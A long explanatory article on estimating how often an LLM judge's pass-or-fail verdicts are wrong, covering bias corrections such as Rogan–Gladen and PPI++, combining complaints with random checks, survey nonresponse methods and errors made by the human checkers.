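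Even with a good test, the corrected estimate can be unreliable if the test's sensitivity or specificity is estimated from few labels. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive and −1.0% if two had.

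A result below 0% or above 100% means the assumed sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed rate. Edwards and colleagues recommend dropping such combinations when testing a range of assumptions. Rounding a negative result up to zero hides this inconsistency.

### An interval for the corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, nevertheless recommend Rogan–Gladen for LLM judges and supply a confidence interval. If the judge grades *n* items, and the calibration set contains *m₁* items that should pass and *m₀* that should fail, the variance is approximately

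*[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀] / J²*

where *se* is sensitivity and *sp* is specificity. The first term is the chance error in the judge's pass rate, and it almost disappears when the judge grades thousands of items. The other two come from the calibration set, and no number of extra verdicts will reduce them.

To make the interval reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues calculate it as if the calibration set contained one more right and one more wrong verdict on items that should pass, and the same for items that should fail. They adjust the judge's pass rate in a similar way. Suppose that in the organisation's 400 checks, the judge was right on 266 of the 280 items that should pass and 106 of the 120 that should fail. The 95% interval is then 66.8% to 73.1%. Human labels alone would give about 65.5% to 74.5%.

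In simulations with 1,000 verdicts, 200 labels, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. An interval around the judge's uncorrected pass rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels between good and bad items. A pilot of about ten of each provides a first estimate of the judge's error rates. The rest of the budget then aims for

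*m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity))*

For the invented judge this ratio is about 0.65, which means 243 good items and 157 bad ones. This split would give a standard error of 1.51 points, compared with 1.55 for an even split and 1.53 for a simple random sample.

That gain is small, and it is hard to get in practice because nobody knows which items are good until a person has labelled them. The organisation would have to label about 525 random items to find 157 that should fail, and by then it might as well use all 525. The rule makes more sense for someone who already has a stock of labelled items and only needs to decide which to run through the judge.

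### When human labels alone do better

Anyone who can afford a calibration set could also use its labels directly, as a plain random sample, and skip the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is the better choice. With a large calibration set and an unlimited number of verdicts, Rogan–Gladen is more precise than the human labels alone only if

*θ(1 − θ) × J² > θ × se(1 − se) + (1 − θ) × sp(1 − sp)*

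The invented judge easily meets this condition, since the left side is 0.145 and the right side is 0.065. But a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above 85.4% to meet it, even in the most favourable case, when half the items should pass.

They then tested seven LLM judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The comparisons involved an old model, Alpaca-13B. None of the seven judges met the condition, but stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer, so newer models may meet it. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating how often people preferred GPT-4's answers.

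The Arena result concerns Rogan–Gladen, not every possible correction. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and half the items should pass. Rogan–Gladen makes 100 human labels worth only 56, but PPI++ makes them worth up to 156 because it uses information in the judge's verdicts that Rogan–Gladen wastes.

The gain from PPI++ can still be too small to notice. Chen and colleagues tried the corrections on three other sets of Arena votes, each comparing Claude Opus 4 with another model. They used 10% of the votes, about 40 to 50, as the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out very little. PPI++ and its close relatives gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. But the ordinary formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide from 40 to 50 human votes alone, so even the best correction seems to have gained nothing here. One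 judge, GPT-5.2, had a J of only about 0.14 on the comparison with Qwen3-235B. Some of the judge's disagreement with the voters may arise because two people often prefer different answers.

Correcting for errors can even turn a right ranking into a wrong one. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their Arena win rates, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the corrected win rates gave the right order in 37 of 100 random splits of the data, and the uncorrected ones in none. But with GPT-4.1, the uncorrected order was right in 86 splits and the corrected one in only 46, because the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, the correction helped again: the corrected order was right in 75 splits and the uncorrected one in 61.

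### Two recommendations, two assumptions

Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ or conditional calibration, while Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen, because the two groups expect the calibration set to come from different sources. They agree on the mathematics, and Lee and colleagues accept that their estimator can have a higher variance.

Chen and colleagues assume that the human-labeled items are a random draw from the items being graded, and leave other cases to future work. Lee and colleagues consider someone who wants to reuse earlier labels, perhaps collected to study the judge's mistakes, on a new batch with a different share of good items.

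Suppose the organisation reuses this year's labels next year, when 90% of the items deserve to pass, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The judge will pass 86.5% of the items. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to exactly 90.0%, and the difference estimator gives 86.6%. Conditional calibration gives 83.8%, which is further off than no correction, because it still uses this year's share of fails that should have passed (12%), while next year's share is over 34%.

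Rogan–Gladen is therefore the right choice for old labels if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether they do when one judge grades different models, with discouraging results. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. For mathematics questions, the values were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.67.

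A small J makes such differences more harmful. Suppose the judge's specificity is ten points lower on a new model's answers than in the calibration set. If 30% of the answers are bad, the judge's pass rate rises by three points, and the Rogan–Gladen correction divides this increase by J. The estimate is 3.6 points too high if J is 0.83, but 15 points too high if J is 0.2. In Fiedler's biology test, using one model's calibration labels to correct both models' scores gave a confident but wrong ranking of the two. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was also further from the truth than the raw verdicts.

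Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with a confidence interval, and not sharing labels between models if the values clearly differ. An interval for the difference that includes zero is only weak reassurance, since a small set of labels can easily miss a real difference. Following the advice also requires much of the labelling that sharing would avoid, because the organisation has to label some of each model's answers to find out whether it can share labels.

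An organisation that can draw a fresh random sample from its own log seems clearly better off doing so and using conditional calibration or PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is for organisations that have to use labels from elsewhere and can defend the claim that the judge has the same error rates on their own log.

### Setting limits on the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes *constrained maximum likelihood*, a method for auditors who already know roughly how good a judge is. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the true pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. In large samples, it is as precise as PPI++. The constrained version considers only values of sensitivity and specificity within set limits, so a few odd labels cannot produce an implausible estimate of the judge's accuracy.

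Good limits on the two rates can be very valuable. If the organisation knew both rates exactly, it would need no human labels, because combining 70.0% with rates of 94.9% and 88.3% gives 70.1%.

Wrong limits bias the estimate. Suppose the organisation insists that its judge's specificity is 95% when it is really 88.3%. The judge's verdicts then imply a pass rate of 72.3%, and 400 human labels barely correct the estimate because the 19,600 verdicts outweigh them. The paper proves that with fixed wrong values, the bias remains however much data of both kinds is collected, while the variance keeps shrinking. The interval therefore narrows around a wrong value, as it does with complaints.

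Slightly wrong limits can still help in a small study, where they remove more chance error than they add bias. As the study grows, this advantage shrinks but the bias remains, so the unconstrained method eventually becomes better. When most items pass, mistakes about sensitivity do more harm than mistakes about specificity. In the example, overstating sensitivity by one point shifts the estimate by about 0.8 points, while the same error in specificity shifts it by less than 0.4.

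The limits can come from outside, but in the paper's experiments they come from the same human labels used for the estimate. They span the range that contains each rate with 75% probability, given the labels. Using these limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and sets separate limits for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce.

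A 9% reduction is equivalent to about 10% more labels. In exchange, the organisation accepts ranges for sensitivity and specificity that will each miss the true value roughly one time in four. The paper also acknowledges that its theory does not cover using the same labels twice. The trade may suit a developer who compares many models and can accept a small bias. The unconstrained estimate is easier to defend when somebody will challenge the figure.

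### A ceiling on the savings

How far could a better correction go? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that there is a ceiling for every unbiased method that uses random labels and pass-or-fail verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and reference labels, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

*1/(1 − ρ²)*

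even with an unlimited supply of verdicts. In the invented example ρ² is about 0.69, so the ceiling is 3.2. Conditional calibration already reaches it, which is why 400 labels were worth about 1,290.

Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the models they grade. If the judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The judge can then at most double the value of the labels, so it saves at most half of them.

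Any judge that is right no more often than a program that passes every answer meets this condition, including many of the judges of Python comments in the first section. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones has a ρ² of about 0.06 on that data. With its verdicts, 100 human labels would give an estimate about as precise as 106 human labels alone.

The limit of two does not apply to the invented judge because its rate of agreement with the reference labels, 92.9%, is higher than the share of items that should pass, 70.1%. In the batch where 98% should pass, its agreement is only 94.7%, so the limit applies, and the actual gain is a factor of 1.27. Judges therefore help least in evaluating the best models, which are often the ones people most want to measure.

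Dorner and colleagues compared the theorem with results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the possible gain was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. These models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on the models used.

There are some ways around this limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could in principle save up to three quarters of the labels, which is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A judge that reports a probability instead of a pass or fail also provides more information. In one test, this raised the gain slightly above two for a model only about five points less accurate than the judge. Stratified sampling might also help, although in tests on strong models the judge rarely more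 than doubled the value of a stratified sample. Biased methods such as constrained likelihood fall outside the theorem, but their extra precision comes from assumptions, not from the verdicts.

High agreement with human labels doesn't by itself guarantee that a judge's verdicts will reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that, at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%, a judge could have exactly the right pass rate and still save no labels.

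### Software and a practical test

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source Python library that collects many of these methods. It includes PPI++ and versions of it for stratified samples, for batches of related items and for samples in which some items were more likely to be selected. It can also combine several judges. With each result, it reports how many human labels would have given the same precision without the judge, so an organisation can see whether its judge was worth running.

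The researchers tested the method on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts had marked about 52.5% of these as showing risky behaviour, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged about 65.5%. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels. Intervals based on the judge alone nearly always missed the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, and the correction made the 100 labels as useful as between 143 and 157 labels. Stratifying by subject area produced the largest gain.

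GLIDE's usual intervals need at least about 50 labels, or 50 in each stratum for a stratified sample. With fewer, the library offers *bootstrap* intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. GLIDE assumes that the calibration set represents the population and does not yet handle differences between them. Merad and colleagues say users violate this assumption more often than any other, typically because they collected the labels earlier than the items they want to correct.

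## How can complaints and random checks be combined?

An organisation that has reviewed 204 challenges can still use the results when it draws a random sample. In the simplest valid design, the challenged verdicts form a separate stratum, like the suspicious ones in an error hunt. A reviewer checks all the challenged verdicts and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose the organisation checks 400 of the verdicts nobody challenged and finds 27 wrong.

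| Stratum | Verdicts | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 204 | 204 | 72 | 72 |
| Unchallenged | 19,796 | 400 | 27 | 1,336 |
| All | 20,000 | 604 | 99 | 1,408 |

The 27 errors are 6.75% of the 400 checks, and 6.75% of 19,796 is 1,336. Adding the 72 known errors gives 1,408, or 7.0% of all verdicts. Dividing 99 by 604, without weighting the strata, would give 16.4%.

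The challenged stratum adds no sampling error because the reviewer checked all of it. The standard error is therefore 0.99 × √(0.0675 × 0.9325/400), or about 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 4.6% to 9.5%. An exact binomial interval for the sampled stratum gives an overall interval of 4.8% to 9.9%.

Kim and Tam (2020), in *Data integration by combining big data and survey sample data*, set out the general theory for combining a random sample with a large, non-random data file. Their estimator needs no assumption about how items got into the file, but it requires knowing which sampled items are also in the file. The organisation can look this up in its log.

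In their version, the random sample comes from the whole population, and the estimator sets aside the sampled items that are also in the file. The organisation could do the same and start its random checks before the deadline for complaints. About four of the 400 verdicts would later be challenged and move to the first stratum. The organisation has to fix the deadline in advance, so that nobody can decide which stratum a verdict belongs to after seeing whether it was right.

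### How much the complaints add

Unchallenged verdicts account for 95% of the estimated errors and all of the chance error in the estimate. If the organisation had ignored the complaints and checked 400 random verdicts from the whole log, its standard error would have been 1.28 points instead of about 1.25. It would have needed about 424 random checks to match the combined design, so reviewing the 204 complaints reduced the standard error as much as about 24 more random checks would have.

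Kim and Tam also compare costs. With the figures above, reviewing complaints just to improve the estimate would be worthwhile only if a review cost less than about an eighth of what a random check costs. But the organisation owes its owners those reviews anyway, so it gets the small gain in precision at no extra cost.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found the same imbalance in job advertisements. A language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so checking a sample of the flagged postings would have suggested that the model was very accurate. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The missed jobs were spread thinly through the large unflagged group, where one checked posting could represent 300. Most of the audit's uncertainty came from this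 group.

### Following up the people who did not answer

This design goes back to 1946, when the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed it for postal surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. Postal questionnaires are cheap, but many people do not return them, and those people may differ from the ones who do. Interviewing everyone in person is expensive. Their solution was to post the questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then interview a random subset of those who did not reply.

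If *n₁* of the *n* people reply and *n₂* do not, the estimate is

*(n₁/n) × average among those who replied + (n₂/n) × average among those interviewed*

If the interviewers visit one in every *k* of the silent people, each interview counts *k* times. The variance is approximately

*S²/n + (k − 1) × (n₂/n) × S₂²/n*

where S² is the variance among everyone and S₂² is the variance among the silent people. The first term is the usual chance error of a random sample, and the second is the price of not interviewing all the silent people. In the complaint design, every owner has had a chance to "reply", so *n* is the whole population of 20,000 and the first term disappears. With 400 checks among 19,796 silent verdicts, *k* is about 49, and the formula again gives a standard error of 1.2 points.

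Carlson's *Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World* illustrates the costs with a sample of 2,000 people. Telephone interviews cost $100 each and succeed with 500 of them. In-person interviews cost $500 each and would succeed with half of the other 1,500. Trying to visit all 1,500 would bring the total cost to $425,000, while visiting a random third would bring it to $175,000 with the same weighted response rate of 62.5%.

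In the cheaper plan, the additional $125,000 mainly reduces bias and hardly improves precision. For a proportion near one half, the margin of error falls only from 4.4 points with the telephone interviews alone to 4.1 points after the extra visits, because each visited person counts three times.

If only completed interviews cost money, the best *k* is the square root of the ratio of the cost of a follow-up interview to the cost of a first-round one. In Carlson's example, a follow-up interview costs five times as much, so *k* is √5, or about 2.2, and the survey should follow up about 45% of the people who didn't respond. The original calculation assumed that everyone followed up would answer, but Carlson gets the same formula without that assumption.

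The method saves most when many people answer the cheap first round, as Houseman notes in *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem*, an early review for the US Department of Agriculture. Only 1% of the organisation's verdicts were challenged, so its complaints save little checking.

According to NORC, an American survey group, the Census Bureau still uses this method in its American Community Survey, which starts with post and telephone calls and then follows up only a subsample of the households that have not responded. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, which deals with surveys of businesses, warns that the variance added by subsampling can cancel out the reduction in bias. This is a real risk when most people have already answered, but not a serious one for the organisation, because so few of its owners complained.

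### Measuring the reporting ratio

Random checks also let us estimate the reporting ratio, which we can't do from complaints alone. Suppose 117 of the 400 random checks were of fails, and 13 of those fails were wrong. That suggests about 644 of the 5,796 unchallenged fails are wrong.

| | Challenged | Unchallenged (estimated) | Share challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fails | 72 | 644 | 10.1% |
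| Right fails | 132 | 5,152 | 2.5% |

The estimated ratio is 10.1/2.5, or about 4. It is based on only 13 errors, and the 95% interval for this batch is about 2.4 to 7.2.

Checking 200 passes and 200 unchallenged fails would narrow the interval to about 2.7 to 6.3, with almost no effect on the precision of the overall error rate. Using all 400 checks on unchallenged fails would narrow it to about 3.0 to 5.4, but would give the organisation no information about its wrong passes. The split design seems better for a first audit.

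### Using complaints between audits

Once the organisation knows the ratio, it can use new complaints to estimate how many of its latest fails are wrong. It divides the odds of a successful challenge by 4 and converts the result back to a percentage. This works only if the ratio has not changed since the audit.

A partial test of that assumption is to divide the number of successful challenges by 0.10 and the number of unsuccessful ones by 0.025. If owners still challenge 10% of wrong fails and 2.5% of right ones, the two results should add up to the number of fails in the log. The table shows the results of the method and the test for later batches of 6,000 fails each.

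| What changed | Successful, unsuccessful | Estimated share of fails that are wrong | True share | Implied number of fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72, 132 | 12% | 12% | 6,000 |
| The judge got worse | 120, 120 | 20% | 20% | 6,000 |
| Publicity attracted weak cases | 144, 528 | 6% | 12% | 22,560 |
| A fee deterred weak cases | 36, 33 | 21% | 12% | 1,680 |
| The judge explained its verdicts better | 108, 123 | 18% | 12% | 6,000 |

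In the publicity example, owners of wrong fails became twice as likely to complain and owners of right fails four times as likely. The ratio of the two complaint rates fell from 4 to 2, so the judge appeared to have improved although it had not. The fee raised the ratio to 8, so the judge appeared to have got worse. Both changes are obvious from the last column, which gives 22,560 and 1,680 fails when the log contains 6,000.

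The test fails in the bottom row because better explanations had two effects that happened to balance. They helped owners recognise real errors and slightly reduced mistaken complaints. An organisation should therefore not rely on an old ratio after changing anything that owners see, even if the numbers are still consistent.

Complaints are more useful for tracking changes in the error rate than for measuring its level. Between the first two rows, the odds of a successful challenge rose by a factor of 1.8, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 2.7. If the ratio stayed the same, whether at 3 or 6, the odds of error among fails rose by the same factor. But complaints cannot be used to track wrong passes, which are about half of this judge's errors.

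### Weighting the complaints

An organisation without random checks might try to correct statistically for the bias in its complaints, usually by *inverse-probability weighting*, also called *propensity weighting*. This method weights complaints as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights random checks, but the organisation has to estimate each owner's chance of complaining from the log. If owners of lab reports are twice as likely to complain as others, each of their complaints counts half as much.

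According to *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018), combining a self-selected sample with a random one requires two assumptions. Everyone must have some chance of taking part in the self-selected sample, and among people with the same recorded characteristics, taking part must be unrelated to the answer. Complaints violate the first assumption because owners of passed items never complain, and the second because owners of failed items are more likely to complain when the verdict is wrong.

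Suppose 1,200 of the 6,000 fails are lab reports. They account for 71 of the 204 challenges, and 29 of those 71 succeed. The other 4,800 fails account for 133 challenges, of which 43 succeed. Weighting each group's success rate by the group's share of all fails gives an estimated error rate among fails of 34.0%, compared with 35.3% without weighting. The true rate is 12%. Weighting corrects for the excess of lab reports among the challenges, but not for the excess of wrong verdicts among the challenged fails within each group.

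Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested weighting by simulating which users would rate chatbot answers. GPT-4 had already scored the answers, about 62% of them as good. When the chance of feedback depended only on the topic, weighting by topic gave an error of 0.2 percentage points. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, the error was 25 points with weighting and 36 without. When they were up to 30 times as likely, the error was 31 points with weighting and 43 without.

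A model that included prior beliefs about how users respond did better. The priors were that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are typically about 2.5 times as likely to respond. The model's error was between 4 and 13 points, and its 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations, though the interval was typically about 40 points wide.

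This is probably more success than a real organisation could expect. The simulation drew the baseline response rates from a range of 2% to 12%, and the model's assumed rate of 7% is the midpoint of that range. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get both facts from any feedback channel, but the log records only the number of complaints and compliments, so estimating the response rates would still require random checks.

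Selective labelling also biases prediction-powered methods. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested several of them on housing data in which expensive homes were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as others to have a recorded price. All gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. Comparing homes with and without recorded prices on other characteristics could not have ruled out this bias, because the selection depended on the price itself.

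Weighting the complaints can work if a random sample shows how the chance of complaining depends on whether the verdict was wrong. *Multiple bias-calibration for adjusting selection bias of non-probability samples using data integration* (2023) covers a similar case, in which volunteers' chance of taking part may depend on their answer and a random sample records the same answer. In the invented example, the random checks suggest that owners challenge about 10% of wrong fails and 2.5% of right ones. Each successful challenge should then count about ten times and each unsuccessful one about forty times, which gives an error rate of 12% among fails. But the random checks had already shown this rate, so any gain in precision has to come from additional information about the items.

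### Modelling who complains

Economists often handle self-selection with a model that James Heckman developed in the 1970s. One equation describes who enters the sample and another the outcome. The model allows unobserved influences on the two to be correlated. For example, owners who know their subject well may be more likely both to complain and to be right. If the model can estimate that correlation, it can correct the overturn rate for it.

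Farahat notes that a recent correction of this type needs an *exclusion restriction* and *joint normality*. An exclusion restriction requires something that affects whether people enter the sample but doesn't affect the outcome. A reminder sent to a random half of owners would qualify, because it might prompt complaints but could not change whether the judge had erred. Joint normality means that the unobserved influences together follow a bell-shaped distribution.

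The reminder is easy to arrange, but nobody can verify the normality assumption from complaints. Suppose reminders double every owner's chance of challenging a fail. Among the 3,000 owners who received a reminder, 72 challenges succeed and 132 do not. Among the other 3,000, 36 succeed and 66 do not. The overturn rate is 35.3% in both groups. Under a Heckman model, this steady rate would imply that complainers are no different from other owners, and so that about 35% of all fails are wrong.

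The model goes wrong because it extrapolates from the 3% to 7% of owners who complained to the more than 90% who did not, using an assumed bell shape that is false here. Treating late complainers as typical of the silent owners could also mislead an auditor. Houseman describes research by Ford and Zeisel (1949) that found cases where early and late replies to postal surveys were about the same, but people who never replied were substantially different.

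*Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* (2020) notes that the population figure generally can't be determined when the selection process is unknown, so weighting and selection models both have to add assumptions. Farahat instead chose to audit both flagged and unflagged items, because this doesn't require a model of the errors.

### What survey researchers have found

Survey researchers have compared adjusted volunteer samples with random ones for years. In *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, Pew Research Center (2023) compared six online surveys of American adults with 28 benchmarks. Three surveys used panels recruited at random and three used people who had signed up themselves, and the average error was twice as large for the volunteer surveys. Pew cautions that the results of any such comparison depend partly on the characteristics used for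 weighting.

More elaborate adjustment does not reliably close the gap. A 2026 presentation by the polling firm Langer Research lists eight studies, published between 2016 and 2025, as evidence that adjusting volunteer surveys does not consistently improve their accuracy. NORC's *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble* mentions recent cases in which random samples gave a prevalence of 5% and volunteer samples gave 45% to 55%. It attributes the difference to fraud, including automated answers from language models, rather than simple bias. NORC runs a randomly recruited panel, so it has an interest in the comparison, and it presumably chose striking cases.

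Complaints are probably a worse starting point than these surveys. People usually join a volunteer panel for reasons that have little to do with most of the questions they answer, but owners challenge a verdict because they think it is wrong.

### Inviting owners at random

Owners know things a reviewer may not, such as what an unusual answer was meant to do or that an attachment went missing. To get this information without relying on whoever complains, an organisation can draw 400 verdicts at random, including passes, and invite their owners to check them.

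The invitation should ask whether the verdict is right, not whether the owner wants to challenge it. Owners whose items wrongly passed still have a reason to keep quiet, so the organisation could promise that nothing they say will lower their result. Without that promise, the answers about passes would be nearly useless.

In their proposal for reporting systems, Dai and colleagues list paying for reports that turn out to describe a real problem as one option, and ask whether it would create bad incentives. It probably would when the goal is to estimate an error rate. An owner who is paid only for finding an error has no reason to report that a verdict is right, and may give up on items where an error would be hard to prove. A flat fee for each completed check avoids this, but it also rewards people who answer without looking, so somebody still has to verify the answers.

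That person should have no stake in the result, which rules out the owner and the team that built the judge. They should examine the alleged errors and at least a random sample of the verdicts that owners called correct. If they examined only the alleged errors, every mistake that an owner overlooked or preferred to keep would count as a correct verdict.

Some owners will not reply. Suppose 300 of the 400 do, and the independent reviewer finds 18 of their verdicts wrong. The error rate in the sample would be 18/400, or 4.5%, if all 100 missing verdicts were right, and 118/400, or 29.5%, if they were all wrong. Allowing for sampling error as well widens the range to about 2.7% to 34%.

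Those limits are wide, but far narrower than the range of 0.36% to 99.3% from complaints alone. Ignoring sampling error, their width equals the share of missing replies, so raising the response rate from 75% to 95% would reduce it from 25 percentage points to 5.

The organisation should follow up a random sample of the missing owners, as Hansen and Hurwitz proposed. Replacing them with more willing owners would not help because, Houseman reports, substitutes tend to resemble the people who answered. If the organisation telephones 50 of the 100 missing owners, all of them cooperate, and the reviewer finds five of their verdicts wrong, each of those errors counts twice. The estimate is then (18 + 10)/400, or 7.0%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

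An organisation auditing its own judge has an advantage over a postal survey because it already holds the work and the verdict. If a reviewer can decide a case without the owner's help, they can still check the verdict when the owner doesn't reply.

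## What if the human checkers are wrong?

A checker can mark a correct verdict as wrong or miss a wrong one. Suppose the organisation's checkers mark 3% of correct verdicts as wrong and miss 10% of wrong ones. If they checked all 20,000 verdicts, they would catch 1,278 of the 1,420 wrong ones, but they would also mark about 557 of the 18,580 correct ones as wrong. The judge's error rate would appear to be 9.2% instead of 7.1%.

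The estimate is too high even though these checkers are more than three times as likely to miss an error as to invent one. Right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 13 to 1, so the checkers have many more chances to invent an error than to miss one. The overestimate grows as real errors become rarer.

| True error rate | Apparent error rate | Share of reported errors that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
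| 1% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 7.1% | 9.2% | 30% |
| 23% | 23% | 10% |
| 40% | 37.8% | 5% |

A judge that never erred would still fail the 59-check plan, which allows no errors, 83% of the time.

### Correcting for the checkers' mistakes

Let *e* be the true error rate, *f* the share of right verdicts that checkers fault, and *m* the share of wrong verdicts that they miss. The apparent error rate *a* is then

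*a = (1 − m) × e + f × (1 − e)*

and solving for *e* gives

*e = (a − f) / (1 − f − m)*

With the figures above, the corrected error rate is (9.18% − 3%)/87%, or 7.1%. This calculation uses the Rogan–Gladen formula, applied to the checker's errors instead of the judge's. Choi and colleagues derive an equivalent correction for people who check a model's answers. They point out that one label per item is generally not enough to determine the true rate if the checkers' reliability is unknown.

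Here *f* and *m* describe how checkers treat this judge's right and wrong verdicts, but an organisation is more likely to know how often its checkers mislabel items in general. To use that figure, it has to assume that the checkers' mistakes are independent of the judge's, given the truth. This means that among items that deserve to pass, checkers must be equally likely to err whether the judge was right or wrong, and the same must hold among items that deserve to fail.

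The assumption that checkers err independently of the judge often fails, because hard items confuse both people and models. Suppose checkers label items as pass or fail and get 4% wrong, or 800 of the 20,000. If half of those mistakes fall on items that the judge also got wrong, the checkers will agree with 400 wrong verdicts and fault 400 right ones. These mistakes cancel out, so the apparent error rate equals the true rate, 7.1%. A correction that assumes independence would wrongly lower it to 3.4%.

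Correcting for checkers' mistakes makes the estimate less precise, even when the correction is valid. With 400 random checks, the standard error rises from 1.28 percentage points to about 1.66 if the organisation knows *f* and *m* exactly. If it has to estimate them from 200 right and 50 wrong verdicts, the standard error is about 2.1 points, and adding to the 400 checks could not bring it below 1.3. Nearly all of that 1.3 points comes from uncertainty about *f*, so when errors are rare, it matters most to measure how often checkers fault right verdicts.

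### Direct checks or a calibrated judge?

Human mistakes also affect methods that supplement a few human labels with a judge's verdicts. If people mislabel items in the calibration set, it measures how often the judge agrees with those people, not how often the judge is right.

Choi and colleagues compared two ways of auditing a model. In direct auditing, people check a random sample of the model's answers. In judge-assisted auditing, a second model grades the answers and a Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts the result. They divided the number of human labels direct auditing needs by the number judge-assisted auditing needs for the same precision, so a ratio above 1 means the judge saves labels.

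Eight models took MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and each graded the other seven, which made 56 pairs and 413,562 usable judgements. The ratio exceeded 1 in only six pairs. The highest was 1.45, when GPT-5.5 graded the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the ratio was 0.25, so using it as the judge would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pair exceeded 1. GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the right answers there but also 40% of the wrong ones.

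The judge's running costs reduce the advantage further. In the six favourable pairs, judge-assisted auditing was cheaper only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

The comparison favored the judge by assuming an ideal mix of right and wrong answers for calibration and ignoring the work of finding them. It also put the judge at a disadvantage by using Rogan–Gladen, which is less precise than other corrections. The experiments treated the tests' answer keys as perfect human labels, so they did not try the correction for checker error.

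### Measuring the checkers

An organisation can measure *f* and *m* by mixing verdicts it already knows to be right or wrong into the ones its checkers see. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included several kinds of error.

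People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the rules for what counts. One table's figure was correct, but people needed similar knowledge to see why, and only 21% accepted it.

Someone who planted only swapped digits would conclude that checkers miss 18% of errors, even though they miss 69% of conceptual ones. The best errors to plant are probably wrong verdicts found in earlier audits of the same judge, though these exclude any errors those audits missed.

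Blind double labelling, which needs no planted items, has two checkers label the same items without seeing each other's labels. A more careful third person then *adjudicates* the items on which they differ. If each checker mislabels 5% of items independently, they will differ on 9.5%. But if they share half of their mistakes, they will differ on only 5%, and an auditor who assumed independence would estimate each checker's error rate at 2.6%. The adjudicator should therefore also examine a random sample of the items on which the checkers agree, to find shared mistakes.

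### What kappa leaves out

High agreement between two human checkers shows that they apply the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people, working blind, scored whether pairs of database entries described the same thing. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.902, conventionally called almost perfect agreement. Yet their average score was right for only 82.7% of the non-matching pairs, though it was right for every matching pair.

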